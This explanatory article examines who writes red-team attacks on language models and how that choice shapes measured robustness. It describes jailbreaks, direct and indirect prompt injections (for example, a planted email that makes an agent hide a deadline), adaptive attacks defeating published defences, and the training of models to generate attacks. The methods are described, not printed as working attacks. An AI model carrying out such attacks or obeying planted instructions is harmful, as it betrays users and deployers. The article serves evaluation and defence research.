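# Who should write red-team attacks: human teams, language models and the validity of robustness tests

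## Attack sets, their authors and how robustness is measured

Red teaming, in artificial intelligence, is the practice of attacking a system to learn how it fails. The term comes from military exercises, in which a "red team" plays the enemy. For a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, it mostly means writing inputs that might make the model do something its developer or user does not want. A collection of these inputs is called an attack set, and its author may be a person, a team or another language model. Human crowds and language models have both written attacks since at least 2022. Testers often measure robustness by the share of attacks that succeed, and treat a low share as a sign of a robust system. That share depends on the author as well as the system, so a target that looks safe against one author can fail badly against another.

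### The parts of a red-team test

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that included every part of such a test. Gray Swan, an AI security company, invited the public to attack 13 models from nine developers. The models worked as agents, meaning they used tools such as an email client, a code repository or a web browser on a user's behalf.

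Each model was a target, the AI system under attack. The target includes any defence around the model, meaning anything added to make attacks fail, such as safety training, a filter on inputs and outputs, or a protective prompt. Whether the defences are switched on affects the results. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card (a developer's account of how it tested a model) for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface, attackers with 200 attempts got through 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. In a constrained coding environment, the same number of attempts produced no successes.

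The competition had 41 scenarios, which are test situations with a fixed task, a goal for the attacker and a rule for success. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a single marketing email in the inbox. The attacker tries to make the assistant mark an important deadline notice as read and leave it out of the summary. Participants could see the whole conversation up to that point and the exact action they had to cause, which is more than most real attackers would know.

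A judge, which can be a person or an automated system, then decides whether the attack worked. In most scenarios Gray Swan used two judges. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's visible reply, mainly on whether it revealed the manipulation. An attack that caused the harmful action but alerted the user did not count as a success.

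The attack success rate depends on the denominator. In one study, excluding duplicates, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. Other studies report the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds. Measured robustness is one minus the rate used.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

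In a jailbreak, a user tries to get around restrictions on what a model may produce. Suppose a developer has trained a model not to swear, and a user asks it to write the lines of a foul-mouthed pirate in a play. If the model swears, the jailbreak has worked.

A direct prompt injection also comes from the user, but it tries to override instructions that rank above the user's, usually those of the company or institution that deployed the model. For example, a school might set up a model as a mathematics tutor that gives hints but never answers. A pupil who poses as the teacher and tells the tutor to drop that rule is attempting a direct prompt injection.

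In an indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. The marketing email is an example, in which the user is the victim. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), attributes the weakness to data and instructions reaching a language model through the same channel, so text meant only as information can act as a command.

Sources define "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" differently. NIST treats a jailbreak as one kind of "direct prompting attack" and a direct prompt injection as another, and the two can overlap. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reserves "prompt injection" for attacks in which a bad actor works against the user, while *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) uses it for both direct and indirect attacks. A success rate for "prompt injection" therefore means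 little unless the tester specifies which kind was tested.

### Static attack sets and adaptive attacks

A static attack set is one that the tester fixes in advance and replays unchanged against every target. An adaptive attack changes in response to how the target or its defence behaves. The distinction does not depend on who writes the attack, although people tend to associate adaptive attacks with humans and static ones with machines. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as static if a language model rewrites it once without seeing the target's reply, and as dynamic, its term for adaptive, if the method queries the target repeatedly and adjusts. By the same rule, a person who submits a list of prompts and never sees the replies has written a static set.

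An attack can also become static when it is saved for reuse. Participants in Gray Swan's competition refined their attacks against live replies, and the organisers then kept 2,679 of the successful ones as a benchmark, a standard test for later models.

The two kinds of test can give very different results. Nasr and colleagues tested two protective prompts, one that marks off trusted text and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Static attacks from a common benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search that revised its attacks as it went succeeded more than 95% of the time against both prompts. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) saw a similar pattern with a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It resisted previously tested attacks much better than the old version, but the attack success rate rose sharply once CAISI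 wrote new attacks for it.

### Finding a weakness and measuring robustness

Some red teams only want to find a weakness, and one success is enough for that. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, give the example of GPT-4o's voice mode, where testers found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. The developer can act on that finding without knowing how often it happens. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken this use of red teaming to an existence proof, which shows that a failure is possible but not how common it is.

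Measuring robustness is harder because it requires a rate, which is useful only if it supports conclusions about attacks outside the test. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a clinical trial, where doctors care about the survival rate because it supports an inference about patients in general. That inference fails if the trial enrolled the wrong people. Red-team testers likewise need to define the population of attacks by stating which goals attackers pursue, what they know and may do, and what counts as success. Otherwise, two rates may differ only because they measure different things.

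Participants in Gray Swan's competition broke all 13 models at least once, so the search for weaknesses gave the same result for every model. The share of attempts that succeeded, however, ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* presents this seventeenfold difference as useful information for anyone choosing a model. When every model can eventually be broken, testers can also measure how much effort it takes. The UK government reported in December 2025 that its AI Security Institute had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, and the Institute tracks how long its red-teamers need to find a general method. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a broadly effective jailbreak costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

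A successful attack shows that the target can fail, but an unsuccessful one may reflect either a strong defence or a weak attacker. The success rate does not distinguish between the two, so how reassuring a low rate is depends on who carried out the attacks. Timm and colleagues accordingly treat their test as a minimum standard, which a model can pass without being secure. NIST warns that evaluations may miss what attackers with more time, resources or luck would find, and Nasr and colleagues hold that the most testers can do is try hard to break a defence and fail.

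### What "human or model" bundles together

The same model can have very different failure rates on different attack sets. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of direct prompt injections written by GPT-Red, a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a rate of 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark of indirect prompt injections. The 20.0% counts a success anywhere within 15 attempts, but that explains little of the difference, since 15 independent attempts at 0.05% each would succeed only about 0.7% of the time. The rest must come from the kind of attack, how each attack set was made, and OpenAI's use of GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

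Asking whether a human or a model wrote the attacks would not identify the cause, because that question combines five things that can vary separately: who writes the attacks, what the author knows about the defence, what feedback the author gets, what budget the author has, and which attacks the tester keeps.

The writer's identity is the hardest factor to isolate. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios copied from the competition, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, in the same setting. It roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack and did better when it could query the target. GPT-Red, which was specially trained for this work, did far better still. The model results differ from one another more than the weakest of them differs from the human result.

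An attacker's knowledge of the defence also affects how often attacks succeed. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, a defence that runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a dummy one and raises an alarm if the model still takes the same actions. The same automated search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON and 95% of the time with full knowledge of how it worked. This comparison covers one defence on one model, so the size of the effect may differ for others.

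Wallace and colleagues tested how much feedback helps an attacking model by comparing two conditions with the same number of queries. The model either made independent attempts or saw the result of each attempt before making the next. Success rates were higher with feedback, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

The budget is how many attempts or queries, or how much time or computing power, an author may use. Schneier on Security quotes a success rate against Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. With a large enough budget, harmful requests can succeed even if nobody writes an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, with the randomness of the replies set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success.

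Organisers can make a test harder by selecting from attacks that have already been written. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes an earlier competition that collected 1.8 million attacks, of which just over 60,000, or about 3%, succeeded. The benchmark the organisers built from those attacks succeeds nearly 100% of the time against the agents they tested. The higher rate comes from using the competition results to assemble a harder test, not from any difference in the participants' skill.

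The question of who should write red-team attacks has two parts. The first is which combination of writer, knowledge, feedback, budget and selection produces a rate that predicts how well a target will withstand the attackers it is likely to face. The second is how to tell which of these factors caused the difference when two authors report different rates for the same target.

### Three typical authors

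In practice, three kinds of author are common. The cheapest is a language model that draws on general knowledge and can generate as large a corpus of attacks as the tester cares to pay for. Such a model may mostly know what is already public. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of well-known attacks to do poorly, because developers patch the ones that circulate widely, and a corpus full of familiar attacks could make a target look more robust than it is. Their own results leave some doubt about this. They rebuilt 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and even random combinations produced 63 broadly effective jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 in 1,000 tries. Experts who chose combinations from the same techniques produced 385 in 500. Public material evidently still works against some targets, but success depends heavily on judgement in using it, which a general model may or may not have.

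An external red team consists of people outside the developer. Ahmad and colleagues value such teams for their expertise and because independence reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest. OpenAI's instructions to external testers can include a description of the existing safeguards, but outsiders often work without that information, and Gray Swan even hid the names of the models. An author who does not know the safeguards may spend much of the budget working out what they are, and may never reach a flaw that would be obvious to anyone who had read the design. The test would then overstate robustness against an attacker who has learned how the defence works, though it might be about right for one who has not. When a crowd writes the attacks, a few skilled participants can account for much of the result, as Dziemian and colleagues suspect happened in their competition.

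A defence's own builders are the clearest case of an informed author. Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to attack their own defences by hand, because whoever proposes a defence is often best placed to see its weaknesses. Builders may aim at a flaw that no outsider would discover, which would make the defence look weaker than it is in use. They may also go easy on their own work, or test it only against the attacks they had in mind when they designed it, which would make it look stronger. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in the original papers, and achieved rates above 90% against most of them. One cannot tell from the original figures whether the builders lacked the incentive, the computing power or the ideas to attack harder.

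## How the author enters the attack success rate

An author can affect a target's attack success rate through the kinds of attack in the set, the number of tries behind each result, the judge's errors and the choice of requests.

### What a success rate estimates

Statisticians distinguish an estimate, the number a study produces, from an estimand, the quantity the researchers want to know. Chouldechova and colleagues apply this distinction to red teaming, where their estimand is the probability that an attack succeeds. This probability has no definite value until the tester defines the population of attacks by specifying a success criterion, a set of attack conditions and a distribution of goals (what attackers want and how often). A real test only approximates these, using a judge for the success criterion and a finite list of requests for the distribution of goals.

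Success rates differ in more than the choice of denominator. Some studies allow a different attack for each goal, while others apply one template to all of them. Some report results on the same requests they used to tune the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often leave these choices ambiguous.

Two rates can be meaningfully compared only if they measure comparable quantities, a requirement that Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence. A clinical trial would violate it by comparing two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. A red-team comparison would violate it if the human author had to obtain working instructions for a crime while the model author only had to obtain a rude word. The problem is harder to see when authors choose their own goals, because one may happen to choose easier goals.

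The other requirement is measurement validity, which means that each rate must accurately estimate its own estimand. A judge that miscounts successes violates it, and so does a list of "harmful" requests that includes harmless ones.

Testers do not always need to use the same procedure for both authors to meet these two requirements. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, where one definition needs different procedures for English and French. Similarly, a person typing into a chat window and a model sending queries through a programming interface can pursue the same goals under the same success criterion. Using the same procedure does not guarantee either requirement, and the comparison can still be misleading if the judge makes more mistakes on one author's results.

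### The author as a mix of attacks

The framework has no separate term for the author, but one is easy to add. Suppose a tester sorts attacks into families, such as role-play, encoded text or false claims of authority. An author can then be described by the share of attacks they write in each family, and a target by its probability of failing against each. The expected attack success rate is the sum, over all families, of the author's share multiplied by the target's failure probability:

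expected rate = (share₁ × failure₁) + (share₂ × failure₂) + …

The following example uses invented numbers for two targets, two authors and three families.

| Attack family | Target A fails | Target B fails | Model author's share | Human author's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2% | 6% | 80% | 40% |
| Less familiar | 10% | 8% | 15% | 30% |
| Unusual | 40% | 15% | 5% | 30% |

Against the model author, target A has an expected rate of 0.80 × 2% + 0.15 × 10% + 0.05 × 40% = 5.1%, and target B has 6.75%, so A looks slightly more robust. Against the human author, A's rate rises to 15.8% and B's only to 9.3%, so B looks clearly more robust. The ranking reverses, although neither target has changed, because A's developers have dealt well with familiar attacks but badly with unusual ones, which the model author seldom writes.

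If a tester mixes the two authors' attacks, A and B have the same attack success rate when about a fifth of the attacks come from the human, and a larger human share reverses the ranking. More attacks from the model author would not help. With 10,000 of them, a tester could place A's rate within about half a percentage point of 5.1%, but the estimate would be no closer to 15.8%. This matters because volume is one of the main attractions of a model-generated corpus.

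The formula assumes that an attack's chance of success depends only on its family. But one author may write better attacks than another within the same family. Two authors' success rates can therefore differ because of which families they choose, how well they write the attacks, or both.

A reversal also requires each target to be weaker in at least one family. If A were at least as robust as B in every family, no mix of families could make A look worse. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), Claude Fable 5 had the lowest attack success rate of three models in nine of ten harm categories, so nearly any author would rank it first. The order of the other two, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1, depends on the mix. Cybersecurity attacks succeeded 9.24% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 was the weakest of the three in seven other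 categories. The categories describe attack goals rather than writing style, but an author who chooses the goals also chooses the mix.

Uneven defences seem to be common. *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that use external tools, classes 10 of its 13 models as "spiky", meaning strong against some of its 20 attack types and weak against others. This definition is fairly loose, since a model needs to meet only one of three measures of spread. Still, attack success rates ranged from 0% to 100% across attack types for each of the 13 models.

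The clearest measured reversals come from changing where an attack appears. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with the same malicious text, placed separately in a tool's output and in the tool's description. Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 changed order between the two locations. Unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs, so a model's rank in one location was a poor guide to its rank in the other. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through tool output and 74.6% through descriptions, while the figures for GPT-4.1 were 54.9% and 6.8%. By the formula above, Gemini-3-Flash would rank as more robust if the author put less than about 40% of attacks in tool descriptions, and GPT-4.1 would if the author put more there.

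The evidence that changing the author reverses model rankings is much weaker. In the test by Timm and colleagues, experts outdid random search against Gemini 3.1 Pro, as they had against Grok 4.5. Against Gemini, experts found 231 broadly effective jailbreaks in 500 tries, and random search found 18 in 1,000. The experts concentrated on a few effective techniques, while random search also used many weak ones. But the order of the models was the same under both methods. Grok 4.5 was the weakest, and neither method found a broadly effective jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For the two weaker models, the experts' success rates and those of random search had a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten combinations of model and subject area, where 1 would mean the same order. Both methods may have found the same weak points because they drew on the same set of techniques.

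An older comparison of human and automated attacks found a similar pattern, if its least comparable figures are excluded. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested three defences with both experienced human red-teamers and six automated attacks. At least one automated attack succeeded on 8.3%, 10.0% and 68.3% of the requests against the three defences, while the humans succeeded on 51.7%, 75.4% and 87.9%. The success rates were very different, but the defences ranked in the same order. The ranking of a fourth defence, CYGNET, did change, with a success rate of 0% for automated attacks and 70.4% for humans. But the automated figure came from the paper that introduced CYGNET, and Li and colleagues warn against comparing it directly with their own. In both studies, changing who chose or wrote the attacks changed the success rate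 greatly and the ranking little or not at all, though neither study compared more than a handful of targets.

### What "inflated" robustness means

Whether 5.1% is a misleading figure for target A depends on what the tester wants to know. The tester may want the success rate under the attackers the target is likely to face, in which case the right shares are those of real attackers. If real attackers resemble the human author, the model-generated corpus inflates A's measured robustness from 84.2% to 94.9%, but B's only from 90.7% to 93.25%. If most of them copy well-known prompts, however, they may resemble the model author, and the human attack set would then make both targets look weaker than they are in use. A model-generated corpus inflates measured robustness only when it contains too few of the attacks that work and that real attackers use.

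A tester may instead want the worst-case rate, which an attacker would achieve by always using the attack family that works best against the target. In the example this is 40% for A and 15% for B. The expected rate is a weighted average, so no mix of these families can exceed those figures. Relative to the worst case, both authors' tests overstate the robustness of both targets, and even the human author's rate for A, 15.8%, is far below 40%.

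Sakib and colleagues calculated a limited worst-case figure by taking the higher of each model's two rates. Testing tool output alone understated that rate by a mean of 9.1 percentage points and a median of 1.4. A few models accounted for most of the mean, especially Gemini-3-Flash, whose rate was understated by 65.8 points. The higher rate covers only the two places they tested, and an attacker might find a third, so a worst-case figure from any real test is a lower bound on the attacker's best result.

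The third possibility is the rate on a fixed benchmark, which is useful for checking whether a new version of a model does better than the last one on the same attacks. The author's shares are part of the definition of this rate. If the model author's corpus is the benchmark, 5.1% is the correct answer for A, however unlike real attacks the corpus may be. Robustness on a benchmark is inflated only if the test goes wrong, for example if the judge misses successes, the tester allows fewer tries than the rules specify, or the developer has trained the target on the benchmark's attacks. It is a mistake to describe a benchmark rate as the rate under real attackers or in the worst case.

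### Repeated tries

The number of tries can change a success rate as much as the choice of attacks. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p at 1%, this gives 1% for one try, about 60% for 90 tries and 98% for 392 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison by Huang and colleagues of two ways of attacking Llama 2 13B Chat. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for an established one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. It sampled eight replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 replies per request. Greedy Coordinate Gradient used 500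 steps to optimise a string of characters to add to the request, but sampled only one reply. The comparison cannot show which method is more effective, because the first rate counts a request as a success if any of its 392 replies succeeded, while the second is based on a single reply.

Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 49 replies at every setting. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 0.2 except at the most random settings, but the rate for at least one success in 49 rose steadily with randomness. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests and raised it for others from almost zero to slightly more. These changes roughly cancel out in an average over single replies, but over many tries the small chances add up and make at least one success more likely.

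The same effect explains the 83% that they obtained by sending plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries each, the best method reached 0.88 against this model and most of the others stayed below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but repeating a plain request did about as well as the best method. The repeated requests were run at a temperature, or randomness setting, of 2.0, which is unusually high. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, used a common default of 0.8 and sent the same model 50 plain requests 100 times each. A language-model judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests, and an informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%. Repetition therefore also works at ordinary settings, at least on an old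 and fairly weak model.

The number of tries per scenario matters when comparing a human author with a model. Suppose each of the human's attacks has a 5% chance of success and each of the model's has a 1% chance. If the human makes 10 tries per scenario and the model makes 392, the human succeeds at least once in 40% of scenarios and the model in 98%. The model gets the higher score even though each of its attacks is a fifth as likely to succeed.

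The formula does not fit adaptive attacks, because an author who learns from each failure will raise p over time. The tries must also differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a rate for N tries means little unless they are "genuinely different attempts", which requires some randomness in the attack, the target or the defence. Sending the same text repeatedly to a target that always gives the same reply amounts to one try.

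A tester also cannot put an average success rate into the formula. Suppose the author assigns each scenario to one family and makes ten independent tries within it. Putting target A's average of 5.1% into the formula gives 41%, but calculating family by family gives 29%, because the extra tries are largely wasted on scenarios that have already been broken. The table shows the earlier example with one try and with ten.

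| Author and tries per scenario | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Model author, 1 try | 5.1% | 6.75% |
| Model author, 10 tries | 29.4% | 49.4% |
| Human author, 1 try | 15.8% | 9.3% |
| Human author, 10 tries | 56.7% | 59.5% |

The ranking of the two targets depends on the number of tries as well as on the author. With the human author's attacks, A looks like the weaker target after one try. After ten, B is slightly weaker again, because A's rate in the unusual family was already close to its ceiling, while B's moderate rates could still rise.

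Nguyen and colleagues observed a reversal of this kind between two attack methods on the model Vicuna. An attack that rewrites the request had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for one that wraps the request in layers of fiction. When they limited each method to five replies per request, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and the fictional attack rose to 66%. They had also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the limit on replies may not explain the whole change.

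### When the judge makes mistakes

So far the judge has been perfect. A real judge has a true positive rate (TPR), the share of real successes that it recognises, and a false positive rate (FPR), the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Let a be the true success rate. Recognised successes then make up TPR × a of all attacks, and false alarms make up FPR × (1 − a). The measured rate is their sum:

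measured rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

If a judge is better than chance and has the same error rates on two systems, the measured gap between their attack success rates is smaller than the true gap, but their order stays the same. If the error rates differ, the judge can create a gap where none exists. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems both truly succeed half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each, yet the measured success rates are 0.60 and 0.46. Those figures imply a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.30 for the first system, against 0.76 and 0.16 for the second. Equal accuracy on both systems is therefore not enough for a fair comparison, because the balance between false positives and false negatives can still differ.

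Real judges vary this much. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reports that one automatic judge had a false positive rate of 1% to 3% on GPT-4o and two Claude models, but 20% to 43% on models with certain added defences. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares judges with human labels on 596 replies. A classifier built for the task recognised 97% of successful attacks, while three general language models recognised between 6% and 65%. The choice of judge affects rankings most when targets have similar success rates. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), rewording the judge's instructions changed the order of models in the middle of the table but rarely moved the safest or least safe models.

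The same formula applies when two authors attack one target. Suppose human and model authors both truly succeed 10% of the time. If the judge recognises every success by the model and has an FPR of 5% on its failures, the model's measured rate is 14.5%. If the judge recognises 90% of the human's successes and has an FPR of 1% on the human's failures, the human's measured rate is 9.9%. The model's measured rate is then almost 50% higher than the human's, only because the judge's error rates differ between the two authors.

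When Li and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge, its errors made automated attacks look better relative to human ones. In the sample they checked, it caught all the successful automated attacks but also accepted many failed ones, including some where the reply answered only part of the request or had nothing to do with it. With the human attacks, it rejected between 6% and 12% of the jailbreaks that human reviewers had approved. The researchers therefore counted a success only when a human reviewer and GPT-4o agreed. Authorship itself may not be the cause of the errors, because the human attacks usually ran over several turns and the automated ones took a single turn.

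A judge often sees only the original request and the target's reply, so the author's prose can affect the verdict only by changing the reply. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that the nonsense characters some automated attacks add to a request may lead to garbled replies that judges mistake for compliance. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar problem with requests translated into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A simple judge that looks for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of these attacks as successes, while a language model with detailed scoring instructions counted 2.7%. In 31 of the 50 Vicuna replies they checked, the model had only translated the request back into English.

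Style could also matter when the judge is a language model. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that such judges tend to favour their own outputs, and that rewriting answers in a uniform style reduces this bias. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that the preference may extend to text from related models. If a target's reply echoes the style of a model-written attack, a related judge might therefore find it more convincing. This is an inference, since both papers examine how judges rate answers, not who wrote the attack.

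Results from Nguyen and colleagues are suggestive but mixed. They used Qwen3-30B both as a judge and to write one set of persuasive attacks. Those attacks had a success rate of 52.7% under the Qwen3 judge, the highest of any method under that judge, but only 6.7% under a separately trained classifier. But PAIR, a method that used Qwen3-30B to score its progress but not to write attacks, had a lower success rate under the Qwen3 judge than under the classifier.

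False positives are especially damaging when each goal is tried many times. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with an FPR of 1% would wrongly count about 39.5% of goals as achieved after 50 tries each, if its errors were independent. With 392 tries the figure would be 98%, even for a target that never failed. These errors raise the measured success rate most for the author who makes the most tries, often a model. They make the target look less robust, whereas the common worry is that a model-generated corpus makes it look too robust. The two biases may partly cancel without the tester noticing either.

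*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked automatic judges against 6,642 human labels. An attack that generates many variations of a request and keeps the best result had the highest success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after a correction for the judge's false positives. The study also found that judges were right little more often than chance and could agree almost unanimously while being wrong. However, the human labellers saw only replies that one automatic judge had already marked as harmful. This excluded most plain refusals, so the near-chance accuracy applies to this harder subset and not to all replies.

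Judge error also matters more as targets resist attacks better. If 0.5% of attacks truly succeed and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, the measured success rate is about 1.4%, and roughly two thirds of the apparent successes are false.

### Requests that are not harmful

The attack success rate will be misleading if some of the requests are harmless, even if the judge recognises compliance perfectly. Chouldechova and colleagues also reviewed the 160 published requests they had sent to Llama 2. The requests were supposed to violate the usage policies of major AI companies, but models had answered between 31% and 52% of them without a jailbreak, depending on the model, and more than 80% in some categories. One request in the adult content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which the policies do not forbid on any reasonable reading.

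Chouldechova and colleagues then checked the ten requests on political activities against OpenAI's policy. They found that answering one of the requests would clearly violate the policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Many of the ten asked whether the model could do something forbidden, such as write campaign material for particular groups, without giving the details needed to do it. A model that says yes and asks for more information has not yet broken the rule. The original study had concluded that jailbreaks were especially successful in this category despite OpenAI's ban. They reject that conclusion as a product of invalid measurement.

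Harmless requests in an attack set make helpful targets look less robust. Suppose a fifth of the requests are harmless, the judge counts any answer as a successful attack, and two targets each fail on 5% of the harmful requests. If the first target answers 95% of the harmless requests, its measured attack success rate is 23%. If the second is overcautious and refuses half of them, its rate is 14%, although it is no better at resisting attacks.

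The author also affects the rate by deciding how many requests are harmless. If another author's set contains only 5% harmless requests, the first target's rate falls from 23% to 9.5%. A tester who did not read the requests could easily conclude that the first author was the better attacker.

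## What human and model authors tend to write

In the invented example, the model author wrote mostly familiar attacks and the human author wrote many unusual ones. This fits the common belief that people attack creatively and models repeat themselves, which studies since 2022 support only in part. Models repeat themselves most when developers train them to produce successful attacks, and people also repeat themselves when their pay encourages it.

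### Making a model-generated corpus

A tester typically builds a model-generated corpus by listing goals, having a model generate attacks, removing duplicates, scoring the rest and keeping the best. Each of these steps can reduce the variety of attacks in the corpus.

The approach goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which used DeepMind's language model Gopher to write questions for a chatbot based on the same model. The main goal was to provoke offensive replies, which a classifier detected. The paper compared four ways of generating the questions. The simplest was to have Gopher continue a list of questions to ask someone. Of half a million distinct questions, 3.7% drew an offensive reply. Adding some of these questions to the prompt as examples, favouring those that had worked, raised the success rate and kept the variety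 about the same. Training Gopher on the successful questions gave a similar success rate with less variety.

The fourth method was reinforcement learning, in which the researchers rewarded Gopher for provoking offensive replies. The most aggressive version succeeded with more than 40% of its questions, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible" because Gopher kept generating versions of one hypothetical question that worked. A reward that depends only on success favors repeating the best attack. Perez and colleagues limited this repetition with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, and a weaker penalty made the questions more successful but less varied.

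Variety also depends on the list of goals, because a goal that nobody lists may never appear in the corpus. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, 2026) point out that most earlier work listed no goals and let a general content-safety classifier define success. A model trained that way might learn to elicit only profanity, even if the classifier recognises many other harms. Their pipeline at Nvidia starts from named goals, such as generating malware. A large model then writes specific examples of each goal, ways to disguise the request and a scoring guide for the judge. Combining the examples and disguises gave 36,220 different instructions for training the author model.

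A model tends to write what its training data made probable. Perez and colleagues warn that this favours some topics and groups of people over others, and they generated hundreds of thousands of questions partly to include rarer subjects. Safety training can also narrow the output, since a model may refuse to write certain attacks. Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRed*, therefore chose an author model with relatively weak safety training. If an author model refuses some goals but not others, its own defences will leave gaps in the corpus.

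A tester can remove duplicates by grouping attacks whose texts are more similar than some threshold and keeping one from each group. This method misses attacks that repeat an idea in different words, and it can discard real variety. *PHANTOM* (2026), a dataset of nearly 30,000 attacks on models that read images, includes some that hide the request in the picture. The texts of these attacks are almost identical, so a text filter would treat very different attacks as copies.

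Scoring and selection shape the corpus further. Diao and colleagues gave their author model personas, or short descriptions of people, and asked it to write harmful requests from each person's point of view. They trained a second model to predict how many of six small target models each request would defeat. Requests that scored six went into a "Hard" set of 820 and those that scored five into a "Medium" set of 6,342, while the author model rewrote low-scoring ones. Among the personas behind the most successful requests, 21% worked in healthcare, 19% in construction and 14% in manufacturing. Some of that skew may come from the original collection of personas, but selecting for success would skew even a balanced one.

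### Training for success without losing variety

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) extended Perez and colleagues' work by also rewarding the author model for novelty. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI instead separated choosing goals from writing attacks. They got some goals by asking a model for a long, varied list and others by converting requests that human red-teamers had already written. Each goal had its own test of success.

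The researchers then trained an author model to write a series of attacks for each goal, rewarding it for making each attack different from the previous ones. In one version, the reward counted only differences in style. To do this, they represented each attack as a list of numbers and removed the part that reflected its goal before comparing attacks.

The table shows their results for jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo. The success rate is the share of attacks that produced a reply flagged by a moderation classifier. Higher variety scores mean the attacks were less alike.

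| How the model wrote attacks | Variety | Variety of style | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no further training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Trained for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Trained with a curiosity reward | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Trained on separate goals, one attack at a time | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Trained on separate goals, in series | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
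| The same, with a reward for varied style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

Separating the goals recovered much of the lost variety with a modest drop in success, but the trained models often did not follow their assigned goals. When Beutel and colleagues counted only attacks that achieved the specific goal, the success rate was 15% for the model trained on one attack at a time and 3% for those trained on a series. The attacks therefore covered far less than the list of goals might suggest. Part of the variety also came from people, since the jailbreak goals were based on human requests.

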